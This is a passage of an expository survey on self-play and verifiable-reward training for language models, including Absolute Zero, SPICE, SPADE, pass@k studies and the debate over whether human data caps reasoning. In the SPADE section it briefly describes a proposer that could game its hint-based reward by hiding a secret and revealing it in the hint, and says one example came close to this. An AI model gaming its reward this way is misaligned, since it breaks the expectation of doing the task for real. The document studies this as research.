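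Zhao and colleagues report a lead of 1.8 points over the best model trained on curated problems (50.4 to 48.6), but the two models had different starting points. Among models that started from the plain version, Absolute Zero finished 1.8 points behind Open-Reasoner-Zero. Among those that started from the coder version, it led comfortably, but AceCoder had trained only on programming, and PRIME-Zero did better in mathematics, by 45.8 to 39.1, although PRIME-Zero's programming got much worse. These comparisons show that a model can get similar results without training on any human-written problems, but not that self-written problems are better than human-written ones.

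The improvement in mathematics is more surprising because the model practised only on Python tasks. Absolute Zero raised the coder version's mathematics score from 23.9 to 39.1. The two AceCoder models that began from the same version gained about four points.

The coder models' gains increased with size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model from Meta, gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on curated problems.

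One experiment casts doubt on how much the proposer's reward matters. When the team prompted the proposer without training it, the plain model's score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. The proposer still used the learner's current weights, so it changed as the solver did, but it got no reward for choosing tasks of the right difficulty. The score fell further, to 43.8, when the proposer could no longer see earlier tasks. Showing it past tasks so that it could write different ones seems to have mattered more than rewarding it for choosing the right difficulty.

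### Auditing "zero data"

Pretraining text is the largest human input here, as it was for R1-Zero. The model could write Python from the start because it had learned from human-written code. Changing the starting model changed the score after training by 3.6 points, twice the reported lead.

The team provided no demonstrations at this stage. They supplied a single problem, a program that returns its input, and say the model could have started without it. Before any updates, the base model drew on its pretraining to write an initial set of tasks for the loop to build on.

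The answers come from general tools that people wrote: the Python interpreter, the test for whether two values are equal, the list of forbidden packages and the check for consistent output. Like the rules of Go, these tools don't contain the answer to any particular task.

The environment's design includes the three task types, the prompts and the reward formula. Removing induction tasks lowered the plain model's score from 46.8 to 43.8, and using only deduction tasks lowered it to 43.3. People's decision to include all three types therefore raised the score more than twice as much as training the proposer did.

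"Zero data" is thus a fair description of the reinforcement-learning stage, apart from one trivial program, but not of the whole model. Zhao and colleagues compare their approach to AlphaZero, which also learned without human supervision but began with random weights. AlphaZero could still make random legal moves until one side won, whereas a language model with random weights would produce strings of unrelated tokens, almost none of which would run as programs.

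### Games, documents and a few examples

Other researchers have kept two roles and put the human input elsewhere. SPIRAL, also from 2025, is closer to TD-Gammon. One model plays both sides of text-based zero-sum games, and the rules determine the winner. According to *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), SPIRAL used three hand-written games: Tic-Tac-Toe, a very small version of poker, and a negotiation over resources. The people who wrote the games supplied no positions or good moves. The model creates the positions by playing, and its opponent improves with it.

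SPIRAL would count as self-play even under the strict definitions from games research. It trains a language model on games such as Tic-Tac-Toe to improve its reasoning in other subjects, but von Neumann's guarantee covers only the games themselves. Two perfect Tic-Tac-Toe players always draw, so a model that masters the game gets no further training signal from it. According to Li and colleagues, SPIRAL's developers identify the supply of new games as the limiting factor.

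*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses much more human-produced material. The proposer reads a passage from one of 20,000 documents and writes a question whose answer the passage supports. The solver, which is the same model, must answer without seeing the passage. The documents come from the web and contain no ready-made questions.

One passage gave the sizes of the Sun and Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the proposer wrote a question about the Moon's diameter, which the passage stated. Much later, it used the same passage to write one about a hypothetical planet whose moon exactly covers its star during an eclipse. This question gave the sizes of the moon and star and the distance to the moon, and the solver had to find the distance to the star. The correct option was the Earth–Sun distance from the passage, but the solver had to work it out by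 comparing ratios.

The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning. The third column gives the scores when a larger model, which was not being trained, wrote the training questions.

| Starting model | No further training | Larger fixed proposer | Absolute Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 43.0 | 40.7 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 45.6 | 46.5 | 48.7 |
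| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 21.0 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 28.2 | 29.4 | 32.4 |

These benchmarks suit SPICE better than Absolute Zero, which trains only on code. Removing the documents is a fairer test of their effect. Qwen3-4B improved from 35.8 to 40.7 without documents and to 43.9 with them, so the documents added 3.2 points, less than half of the total improvement. Mathematical documents alone gave the best mathematics scores, and general documents alone gave the best general reasoning scores.

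R-Few, from *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), uses problems that already have answers. The proposer sees between zero and five human-labelled examples each time it writes a question. The solver trains on both the human examples and suitable questions from the proposer. The "few" in the name describes the prompt better than the dataset, because the examples come from a pool of about 2,300 or 11,600, 1% or 5% of a larger collection.

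With the larger pool, still a small sample of the human problems, R-Few raised Qwen3-8B's average on nine benchmarks from 49.9 to 56.7. General-Reasoner, which trained on the full collection of 232,000 problems, scored 56.0. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, General-Reasoner scored higher, at 54.3 to R-Few's 50.7.

The proposer and solver in R-Few have separate weights, but both start as copies of the same model. They could swap roles, so R-Few passes the test applied to Alice and Bob more easily than that pair does.

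| Human input | Absolute Zero | SPIRAL | SPICE | R-Few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Demonstrations | None | None | None | A short warm-up to teach the proposer its format |
| Problems | One trivial program | None beyond the games | 20,000 documents without questions | About 2,300 or 11,600 questions |
| Answers and verifiers | Python and its checks | Rules of the games | Answers in the documents, a program that matches them | Human answers; majority vote on the model's own questions |
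| Environment | Task types, prompts, rewards | Three games | Question formats, prompts, rewards | Prompts, rewards, range of difficulty |

### SPICE as a test of the definition

SPICE is the most useful of these systems for deciding what "self-play" should mean, because it has two roles and uses human data by design. If self-play requires the absence of human data, SPICE (which scored 43.9) does not qualify, but the version without documents (which scored 40.7) does, even though both have the same roles, rewards and method of updating the weights, and differ only in whether they use documents.

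Someone who favours the narrower meaning of self-play could reply that new situations in Go come from the other player's moves, while in SPICE they might come mainly from web documents. If so, the proposer would just be turning existing text into questions, much as AlphaProof's translator turned ordinary problems into formal ones.

In the SPICE experiments, Liu and colleagues froze the solver at step 200 and gave it questions that later versions of the proposer had written from a fixed set of 128 documents. The solver's success rate fell from 55% to 35%. Since the documents stayed the same, the added difficulty came from the proposer, which had become better at writing hard questions. When they froze the proposer at step 200, the success rate of later solvers rose from 55% to 85%. SPICE also improved less when the proposer did not learn.

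In SPICE, the documents supply the subject matter and answers, and the proposer makes the problems harder as training proceeds. SPICE is self-play under the structural test, but it uses human data at every stage, so anyone who calls it self-play should also mention the documents.

### The multiplication objection

A proposer might make problems harder in a useless way. In the Latent Space interview, Noam Brown gave the example of a model that generates a problem the solver can't solve, the product of two 30-digit numbers.

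Making the game difficult for the opponent is the same as playing well in Go, but a difficult mathematics question can be worthless. When the interviewer asked what the objective should be instead of difficulty, Brown said many people were thinking about it.

One reply is to design the reward better. Absolute Zero's reward already excludes impossible problems. SPICE's reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time:

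$$r=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(v-0.25)^2}{0.02}\right),\qquad v=\bar r(1-\bar r).$$

R-Few also favours a success rate of one half, and deducts a penalty for repeated questions. The table leaves that penalty out.

| Successes in 8 attempts | Absolute Zero | SPICE | R-Few |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
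| 8 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

When Liu and colleagues used Absolute Zero's reward formula in SPICE, the score fell from 44.9 to 40.7.

But all three formulas depend only on how often the solver succeeds, so Brown's objection still applies. Multiplication is a valid task in Absolute Zero. The program takes one line and gives the same output every time, and Python can check the answer. If multiplying 30-digit numbers is too hard for the solver, the proposer can use 12-digit numbers, then move to 13 digits when the solver improves. The proposer could generate tasks of ideal difficulty indefinitely this way without teaching the solver much beyond multiplication.

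In R-Zero, a model writes and answers questions without documents or examples. Yu and colleagues similarly found that these questions became harder during training mainly because they became much longer, not because they needed deeper reasoning. R-Few's questions also became harder, but their length stayed about the same.

Absolute Zero's improvement in mathematics, however, is evidence that its tasks were useful, since training on pointless tasks should not have helped so much. It is weaker evidence that the proposer's reward made them useful, because most of the improvement remained when the proposer received no training. The base model may have written reasonably useful programs simply because it had learned from programs that people found useful.

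This suggests a different reply to Brown, which is to base the problems on something people made. A question about eclipses comes from a passage that someone thought worth writing. Using a document doesn't guarantee a good question, as the one about the Moon's diameter shows, but it makes endless multiplication problems less likely. Human data here indicates which problems are worth solving, whereas in AlphaGo it showed the model how to solve them. In Go, the rules already determine which problems matter.

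A third reply changes what counts as difficulty. In the method that *SPADE* introduced in August 2026, the proposer writes a whole interactive environment as a Python program, along with a hint that must not give away the answer. The solver tries the environment with and without the hint, and the proposer's reward includes the difference:

$$r_{\text{hint}}=\bar r_{\text{with hint}}-\bar r_{\text{without hint}}.$$

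A hint should help a lot when a problem is hard because it needs an idea, but a hint such as "multiply one digit at a time" should help very little when the problem is hard because it involves hundreds of small steps. Multiplication problems would therefore get almost nothing from this part of the reward.

A multiplication environment with a useless hint would still earn about 0.6 if its success rate were between 40% and 60%, because 60% of the reward depends on being in that range. The other 40% depends on the difference the hint makes, so a useful hint could add up to 0.4. The update compares environments designed for the same skill, so training would favour the ones with useful hints. The proposer could also exploit the formula by hiding an arbitrary secret and revealing most of it in the hint. One of the paper's examples comes close to this. The hint gave the solver nearly the whole pattern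 it was supposed to find by probing, and the solver's average score rose from 0 to 1.

### What changed in 2026

SPADE shows that training of this kind works on a larger model than the earlier experiments used. It raised the average score of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on eight benchmarks from 50.2 to 58.3. The same model reached 53.0 after training on a fixed collection of environments that people had engineered, and also after training on environments that GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, had written in advance.

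In SPADE, the proposer does work that people did in Absolute Zero. It writes the rules of each environment and the code that awards points, so part of the verifier now comes from the model too. People still supply the tests for rejecting code that doesn't run, as well as 15,000 documents on mathematics and science that the proposer uses for ideas. Without the documents, the score fell to 53.5, and at one point the proposer wrote the same maze 41 times in a row.

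The small loss from leaving the proposer untrained in Absolute Zero looks specific to that system. In SPADE, removing both proposer training and the proposer's memory of past environments left the model with a best score of 40.5, almost ten points lower than before any training, though this experiment can't show how much each contributed. In R-Few, removing only the proposer's training lowered the mathematics average from 71.0 to 68.0.

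GameSmith, from October 2026, addresses SPIRAL's shortage of games. One language model designs new zero-sum games and another writes the code, using templates that fix how each game awards wins and hides information. A model from a different family then programs the same game independently, and the team rejects the game if the two versions disagree. The process started with SPIRAL's three games and produced 26 new ones. The models that design the games are not versions of the learner and don't change as it trains, so self-play begins only when the learner plays the games.

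Self-play accounts for little of the result. Qwen3-4B's average on 13 benchmarks rose from 45.5 to 64.9, but 17.0 of those 19.4 points came from distillation on a larger model's reasoning as it played the games, and only 2.4 came from self-play. On three other models, self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. The games were useful largely because they gave the larger model something to reason about in writing. When Li and colleagues removed that reasoning from the training data and kept only the moves, the score dropped to 28.8, well below the original 45.5.

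*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reuses the idea behind Alice and Bob. The proposer explores an environment that people built, such as a simulated household or a set of phone-style apps, and carries out each task before setting it. The solver starts from the same situation and has to reach the same result, so every task is possible. The proposer also records intermediate results, and the solver earns partial credit for reaching them, so it can learn even when every attempt fails.

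The set of apps is called AppWorld, and its creators spent five months producing its data. A model with 30 billion parameters scored 25.2% before training and 59.7% after practising on its own tasks. Practice on the human-written tasks took it to 62.7%, and practice on its own tasks followed by the human-written ones took it to 69.2%. The combined run had 200 more training steps than the run on human tasks alone, so some of its advantage may come from the extra practice. Even so, the two sources of tasks worked well together. The model's own tasks raised its score to within three points of what the human-written ones achieved, though it was practising in apps that people had built.

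## Whether pretraining on human text makes a difference in kind

The models that wrote their own problems still started as base models. Explorer-Zero's learner could read a task and operate an app because it had first learned from text that people wrote, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from random weights. According to one argument, the two are therefore not comparable, however little human data the later stages of training use:

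1. A base model already contains human reasoning, because it learned to predict text that includes people's worked solutions.
2. Later training only selects from what the base model contains.
3. AlphaGo Zero had no human play to select from, so nothing built on a base model is comparable to it.

People who make this argument often go further and claim that no system could learn to reason without human text, and that a system trained on human text can't exceed human level.

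It is easy to accept that base models contain human reasoning, but much harder to establish whether later training only selects from it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sampled answers to hard AIME problems from Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, without showing it any worked examples. One problem asked how many residents of a town own all four of the listed items. The model, which had learned from text alone, got a negative number, wrote that there was an error in its calculations, and tried another approach.

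### What pass@k measures

Ordinary accuracy can't settle the question, because a model that fails a problem nine times in ten may still be able to solve it. Researchers therefore let the model try $k$ times and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. The share of problems solved this way is pass@k. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

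$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After RLVR, the model solves A 90% of the time and never solves B.

| Attempts allowed | Base model on A | Base model on B | Base model's average | Trained model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 11% | 45% |
| 8 | 83% | 15% | 49% | 50% |
| 16 | 97% | 28% | 62% | 50% |
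| 256 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 50% |

The trained model is four times as accurate on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it soon after the eighth attempt. The trained model is therefore the better choice for getting one answer. However, it can no longer solve problem B, which matters when the aim is to find out which problems a model can solve at all.

Researchers estimate pass@$k$ by drawing $n$ answers, counting the $c$ correct ones, and computing the chance that $k$ answers picked at random from the $n$ would include a correct one, which is $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. With 10 answers, 2 of them correct, pass@3 is $1-56/120$, or about 53%.

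### The evidence that training selects

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher at small $k$, but the base models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at $k=128$.

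The table follows one run in which Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Practice problems, pass@1 | Practice problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

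After training, single-attempt accuracy on the practice problems more than quadrupled, but the share of new problems the model could solve fell by five percentage points. On the 2024 AIME, a base model given many attempts solved 23 of the 30 problems. Its RLVR version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed and failed four that the starting model had solved.

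Yue and colleagues also checked how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model, and found that these answers resembled the ones the base model was most likely to write. They used only two AIME problems, so this check adds little to the pass@k results.

With distillation, by contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at both small and large $k$. Yue and colleagues conclude that a stronger teacher can introduce new reasoning patterns and that current RLVR doesn't. But R1 had itself learned largely through RLVR, starting from a much larger base model. If RLVR adds no new patterns, the ones the smaller model gained from R1 must have come mostly from the larger model's pretraining.

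The paper's claim that base models "consistently" overtake the trained ones is slightly too strong for its own numbers. In a comparison of six reinforcement-learning algorithms, three finished above the base model's pass@256 on the new problems, and all six did so on MATH-500, an easier benchmark, though by about one point or less. The trained models fell clearly behind with further training, which is the opposite of what one would expect if RLVR were steadily adding abilities.

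### Longer training

Yue and colleagues' run lasted 450 steps, while R1-Zero's lasted 10,400, so Yue's training may have ended too early for the models to discover anything. ProRL, a 2025 method, extends reinforcement learning to thousands of steps. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), ProRL's developers argue that the longer training expands what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base model. Wen and colleagues summarize the same work more cautiously, saying that the developers found new reasoning patterns but acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

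More training steps eventually stop helping. *BroRL* (2025) started from a ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps. With 16 answers sampled per problem, further training made it stagnate and then get worse, but with 512 it improved again. This may be because small groups rarely contain a correct answer to a hard problem, so training can rarely reinforce one. If the model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, a group of 16 answers contains a correct one about 8% of the time, compared with about 92% for a group of 512.

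Yue and colleagues saw a weaker version of this effect. Sampling 32 answers instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large $k$. They left open whether a much bigger run would change the result.

### Grading the reasoning as well as the answer

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with a thousand attempts can get some right by luck. Wen and colleagues argue that this inflates the base model's score at large $k$. They introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning, are correct. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by RLVR on about 17,000 mathematics problems.

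The base model caught up with the trained model under the ordinary measure, as Yue and colleagues had found. Under the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME for up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was larger on the 2025 exam, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. The difference was smaller on MATH-500 and another contest set, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

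The answer about the town's residents shows the problem with checking only final answers. Yue and colleagues print it as a correct response, and both its method and its final answer, 73, are right. But the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two errors of 100 cancel when it subtracts one total from the other. A strict grader would reject this solution, although it is far from a blind guess.

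Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection. They removed AIME problems that the base model could guess without reasoning, then read by hand some solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. They found at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge for the base model, and for four of six for the trained model. These samples are tiny, and the residents problem shows that readers can miss mistakes.

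Wen and colleagues' method also has a weakness. They used a language model from the DeepSeek-R1 family as the grader, and it may be more likely to approve reasoning written in a style like its own. They inspected cases in which the grader had rejected every correct-looking answer. This tests whether the grader was too strict, but not whether it was too lenient with the trained model.

Programs are easier to grade, because one that passes a full set of hidden tests is very unlikely to be a guess. Yue and colleagues found the usual crossover in programming, but Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B, another RLVR model, kept its lead at large $k$ on most versions of a programming benchmark. This is evidence that RLVR can expand the range of problems a model can solve, but it doesn't show whether the same holds for a plain base model, because AceReason's starting model had already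 learned from R1's solutions.

### Why a model loses problems it could once solve

A falling pass@k might hide real gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that most RLVR updates can't improve pass@256 at all. If one answer in eight is correct, the estimated chance of success within 256 attempts is already

$$1-(7/8)^{256}\approx 1 .$$

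Further training on that problem makes the model solve it more reliably. It also makes the model rely more on the approaches it already uses most, so it can lose rare successes on other problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly traces the losses to problems that the base model solves only occasionally, where training can lead the model to settle on a wrong approach before it has sampled a right one.

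Chen and colleagues followed problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable early in ordinary RLVR training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so it could solve fewer problems overall. They then updated the model only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong. Standard GRPO provides no training signal in such cases, so Chen and colleagues gave every wrong answer a fixed reward of −1, which made each one less likely. On the harder benchmarks, pass@256 rose above the base model's, even though the model had trained only on its own mistakes.

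A method they built on this idea matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks. The gains were under half a point except on the 2025 AIME, where the score rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. The experiments used one training set and a 7-billion-parameter model. The newly solved problems also may not have been "unsolvable" beforehand, since a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time.

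The stage at which reinforcement learning starts may also matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied it directly to a model partway through pretraining and raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When supervised fine-tuning came first, the fine-tuning raised pass@32 and reinforcement learning then lowered it slightly.

Models that act over many steps have produced a more favourable result. *KARL* (2026) trained a model to search for information, and the trained model scored higher with two attempts than the starting model did with sixteen. The improvement is large, but the result is less conclusive because the starting models in Yue and colleagues' experiments often needed many more than sixteen attempts to catch up.

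### Selecting solutions or assembling them

A model might have learned every step of a solution without ever combining them. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues taught a model two functions, $f$ and $g$, separately and withheld problems that required $f(g(x))$. Reinforcement learning then helped the model combine the functions, and the skill carried over to new settings. A model that learns this way draws the parts of a solution, but not the whole solution, from its earlier training.

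*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result. Its models practised on chains of three to five small algebra problems, where each problem used the answer to the one before. Reinforcement learning taught the models to solve these chains if fine-tuning had included chains of two, but it produced no improvement if fine-tuning had covered only single problems, even though the models could solve each problem separately. The paper notes the conflict with Yuan and colleagues, which nobody has yet explained. The two experiments together cast doubt on the idea that RLVR only picks out complete solutions, since even in *Select and Improve*, the less favourable of the two, models learned to solve chains longer than any in their fine-tuning data.

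The case for selection is stronger for factual recall. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made models much better at recalling facts in a few attempts, but their lead over the versions without that training shrank as the number of attempts approached 256. A model can't learn the name of a river it has never read about by practising answers, because practice can only bring out names the model already tends to produce.

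### Absolute Zero and what "already there" means

Absolute Zero removes human-written problems from reinforcement learning, so it can be used to test whether those problems cause the pattern. Chae and colleagues compared Absolute Zero models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with their starting models on two programming benchmarks and AIME. They found the same pattern, with the self-play models doing better when given few attempts and the starting models doing better when given many.

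Self-play did not lift these models past their starting points at large $k$, and the drop there was not statistically significant. Chae and colleagues take this as a sign that self-play preserves the starting model's reach better than standard RLVR does, perhaps because the proposer keeps supplying varied tasks. The result doesn't establish this, because a significance test can miss a real drop, especially on an exam with 30 problems. Showing that one method loses less than another also requires comparing the two directly. The models' outputs became less varied during training, as they do under RLVR, and this happened faster when the proposer was learning too.

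Chae and colleagues add a formal argument that self-play can't produce solutions that had zero probability in the base model. Such training reinforces answers that the model has sampled, and the model can't sample an answer that has zero probability.

The claim that training only selects solutions already in the base model shows very little if taken literally, because a language model assigns at least a tiny probability to every string of tokens, including correct proofs of theorems that nobody has proved. Suppose a solution requires 100 good choices in a row and the base model makes each one half the time. It will complete the solution about once in $10^{30}$ attempts. If training raises the chance of each good choice to 99%, the model succeeds 37% of the time. The solution was technically already in the base model, but nobody could have found it by sampling from it.

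If R1-Zero doesn't count as self-play because its training only selects from what the network could already produce, then AlphaGo Zero doesn't count either. AlphaGo Zero's network started out giving every legal move some probability, so it could already have produced every game it later played. The chance of producing any particular game at random was about one in $10^{360}$, assuming about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns.

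The selection claim therefore needs a practical cutoff, and pass@k provides one. Yue and colleagues concede that even random typing would succeed given an astronomical number of attempts, but the base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024. This distinguishes these models from AlphaGo Zero, which began nowhere near strong play. But the finding concerns how far particular training runs moved particular models, mostly small ones, and a longer or better run could move them further.

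Yue and colleagues suggest that pretraining on human text makes reasoning training possible but may also keep the model close to where it started. There are so many possible texts that a model without pretraining would almost never find a correct answer to reinforce. Pretraining steers the model towards sensible text, where it can find correct answers. But the model then rarely departs from what it learned in pretraining, and when it does, it mostly produces nonsense that earns no reward.

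### Learning mathematics from axioms alone

At least some formal reasoning can be learned without human text. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) presents Minimo, a system that starts with random weights and the axioms of one area of mathematics. A single model proposes statements and tries to prove them, so it is both proposer and solver in the same sense as the model in Absolute Zero.

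An untrained model writes gibberish, so at each point in a statement, Minimo computes which symbols could legally come next, and the model chooses among those. Even a model with random weights then produces well-formed statements. A tree search guided by the model looks for a proof, using only steps that a proof checker defines as legal, and the proofs that the search finds become training data. The model also learns to label statements by difficulty, so that the system can prompt it for hard ones.

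In the early batches, the search proved only 10–20% of the statements, so Minimo reuses failed attempts. For example, if it conjectures that $2+1=0$, the search can't prove this but may prove that $2+1=3$ along the way. The system then treats the attempt as a successful proof of $2+1=3$. Without this step, the model drifted towards proposing only easy statements.

Poesia and colleagues ran five rounds of 200 conjectures each in logic, arithmetic and group theory, the study of abstract symmetries. In group theory, the average proof of a generated conjecture grew from 2.67 steps to 5, and the longest from 4 steps to 9. They also tested the logic and arithmetic models on theorems that people had chosen, 35 from a logic textbook and 10 from a game that teaches formal proof. The models weren't trained on these theorems but proved more of them as training went on. Only the final arithmetic model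 could prove the successor form of $(n+1)+m=(n+m)+1$, which requires induction on the right variable.

These are elementary results, and Minimo is unlikely to get far beyond them in its present form. It can't save a theorem and use it in a later proof, so every proof starts again from the axioms and soon becomes too long to find. Its hardest conjectures were mostly longer versions of dull ones. The group-theory statement with the longest proof is that if $e=(g^{-1})^2$, then $e^2=e(e(e((g^{-1})^2)))$, where $e$ is the element that changes nothing. Noam Brown's multiplication objection applies here too, because Minimo had learned to make problems hard but nothing in its training indicated which problems mathematicians would care about.

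### Pretraining without any human text

Minimo reasons in a formal language, while Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) applied self-play to pretraining itself in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*. They trained two networks, a generator and a learner, together from random weights. The generator writes short programs, a computer runs them, and the learner tries to predict each program's output one byte at a time. The programs use a tiny language in which every string of instructions runs, so here too an untrained network can take part.

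The difficult choice was how to reward the generator. Rewarding it for outputs that are hard to predict would encourage random noise, which is as hard as possible and teaches nothing. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward programs that continue what the learner has been managing to learn. For a program with output $y$ in round $e$, the reward is

$$r=\big|\big\langle \nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(y;\theta_e),\;P_e\odot(\theta_{\lfloor e/2\rfloor}-\theta_e)\big\rangle\big| .$$

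The first part is the gradient, which is how the output would push the learner's weights. The second is the change in the weights since the halfway point of training so far, with $P_e$ adjusting the scale of each weight. Suppose the learner has two weights with equal scales, and their recent movement is $(3,0)$. A program with gradient $(2,0)$ scores 6. Noise with gradient $(0,5)$ pushes in an unrelated direction and scores 0. A pattern the learner has nearly mastered, with gradient $(0.01,0)$, scores 0.03.

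The largest runs used 34 billion tokens of generated data. The team then tested the learner, without further training, on English text, code, images, speech, music and DNA. Its predictions improved as the team used more computing power, following a power law like those seen in training on real data. A learner trained on randomly chosen programs in the same language improved much more slowly. One reason is that the generator found programs with useful patterns. For example, it produced the Fibonacci sequence by round 512, while random sampling would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average.

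The learner could also infer a rule from examples in its input. It reversed strings and looked up paired items with close to 100% accuracy. When adding numbers, it needed about four examples to get the lower half of each answer's binary digits right and about eight to get the upper half right.

Predicting English bytes better than before is a long way from understanding English. The learner has never seen a word, but it can exploit the fact that text repeats itself. Cowsik and colleagues separate two kinds of information that ordinary pretraining mixes together. Universal structure, such as copying and nesting, appears in many kinds of data, while contingent information consists of facts about a particular world. They write the prediction error as

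$$\text{error}=m+\frac{k_1}{N^{a}}+\frac{k_2}{W^{b}}+\frac{k_3}{U^{c}},$$

where $N$ is the size of the model, $W$ the amount of contingent information, $U$ the amount of universal structure and $m$ an error that nothing can remove. The other letters are positive constants. Self-play can increase $U$ indefinitely, but it leaves $W$ where it was. However long the two networks train, they will never find out the capital of France.

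The models had fewer than 25 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of the smaller of the two models that Chae and colleagues tested. The team also used some human input, picking the reward after trying several and choosing settings such as the learning rate partly by checking predictions on web text and DNA, though they never trained on either. Data from hand-designed grammars still worked better for text and code. Science X's *AI learns to predict the world without ever seeing it* quotes Yoav Levine, who supervised the study, as saying that the study disproved the assumption that a model must first learn from large amounts of real data. His claim is fair for general pattern-finding, but he also calls the work a proof of concept, and nobody has shown that a system trained this way could solve an olympiad problem.

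*PRECOCIAL* (2026) has a similar goal but relies more on people. It searches for a program whose output makes good pretraining data. The search starts from a program that its developers wrote by hand, and it judges each candidate by how well it prepares a model for real data.

### Does human data impose a human ceiling?

A model that perfectly imitated human text would write about as well as people do, but a system that starts from human data can surpass people if it also learns from results. AlphaGo, for example, started from human games and beat Lee Sedol. Because Go has a clear winner, though, AlphaGo's success didn't settle whether models trained on language could also surpass their sources.

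In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier about how many pairs among $n$ points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that a square grid of suitable size was close to the best arrangement, which would make the number of pairs grow barely faster than $n$. The model found arrangements with more such pairs. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports the mathematician Will Sawin's estimate that the gain is about 1% more pairs each time the number of points doubles. This gain compounds without limit, which the conjecture had ruled out. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

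The methods had been standard in algebraic number theory for decades, but almost nobody had expected them to help with this problem. According to Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website on Erdős's problems, a person would have had to do four things to find the proof: spend serious time on the problem, work on the assumption that Erdős was wrong, think of moving his construction into other number systems, and know a specialised part of number theory. The mathematician Timothy Gowers would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation.

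An Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews objects that the model combined existing ideas and "didn't pioneer any genuinely new techniques". This describes the proof reasonably well, but it implies a limit much higher than the original ceiling. Human text contains the work of thousands of specialists, and no person has mastered all of it. A model that could only combine what those specialists wrote could still go well beyond any of them. People also discover a great deal by applying known techniques where nobody had thought to use them.

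We can't tell from the result which part of training produced the ability. According to a company statement in Telegraph India's *OpenAI solved an 80-year-old puzzle*, the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model. OpenAI says it did not train the model specifically for mathematics, build software around it to search for proofs, or aim it at this problem. Live Science's *OpenAI's internal AI model just solved an 80-year-old math problem* adds that the research paper includes the prompt. OpenAI's statement does not describe the pretraining text, the problems used in reinforcement learning, or whether the model ever trained with copies of itself. A model "not trained specifically for mathematics" could still have been trained on a great deal of mathematics as part of a general mixture.

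So a defender of the selection claim could say that the base model could already produce the proof. Checking this would require sampling the base model many times on the same problem, which outsiders can't do. If the base model produced the proof once in a thousand attempts, the selection claim would hold, but it would no longer be a reason to think that selection is a serious limit. If it never produced the proof, reinforcement learning would have added something important.

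### What "in kind" could mean

The claim that human text makes a difference in kind could mean that systems that start from it face a limit that systems without it can pass. Nothing so far supports this. The limit that Yue and colleagues found is relative to each base model, and the unit distance proof shows that such a limit, if it holds for large models, can be higher than what people had achieved. On questions about the actual world, systems that start without human data have the lower limit, because self-play cannot supply the facts.

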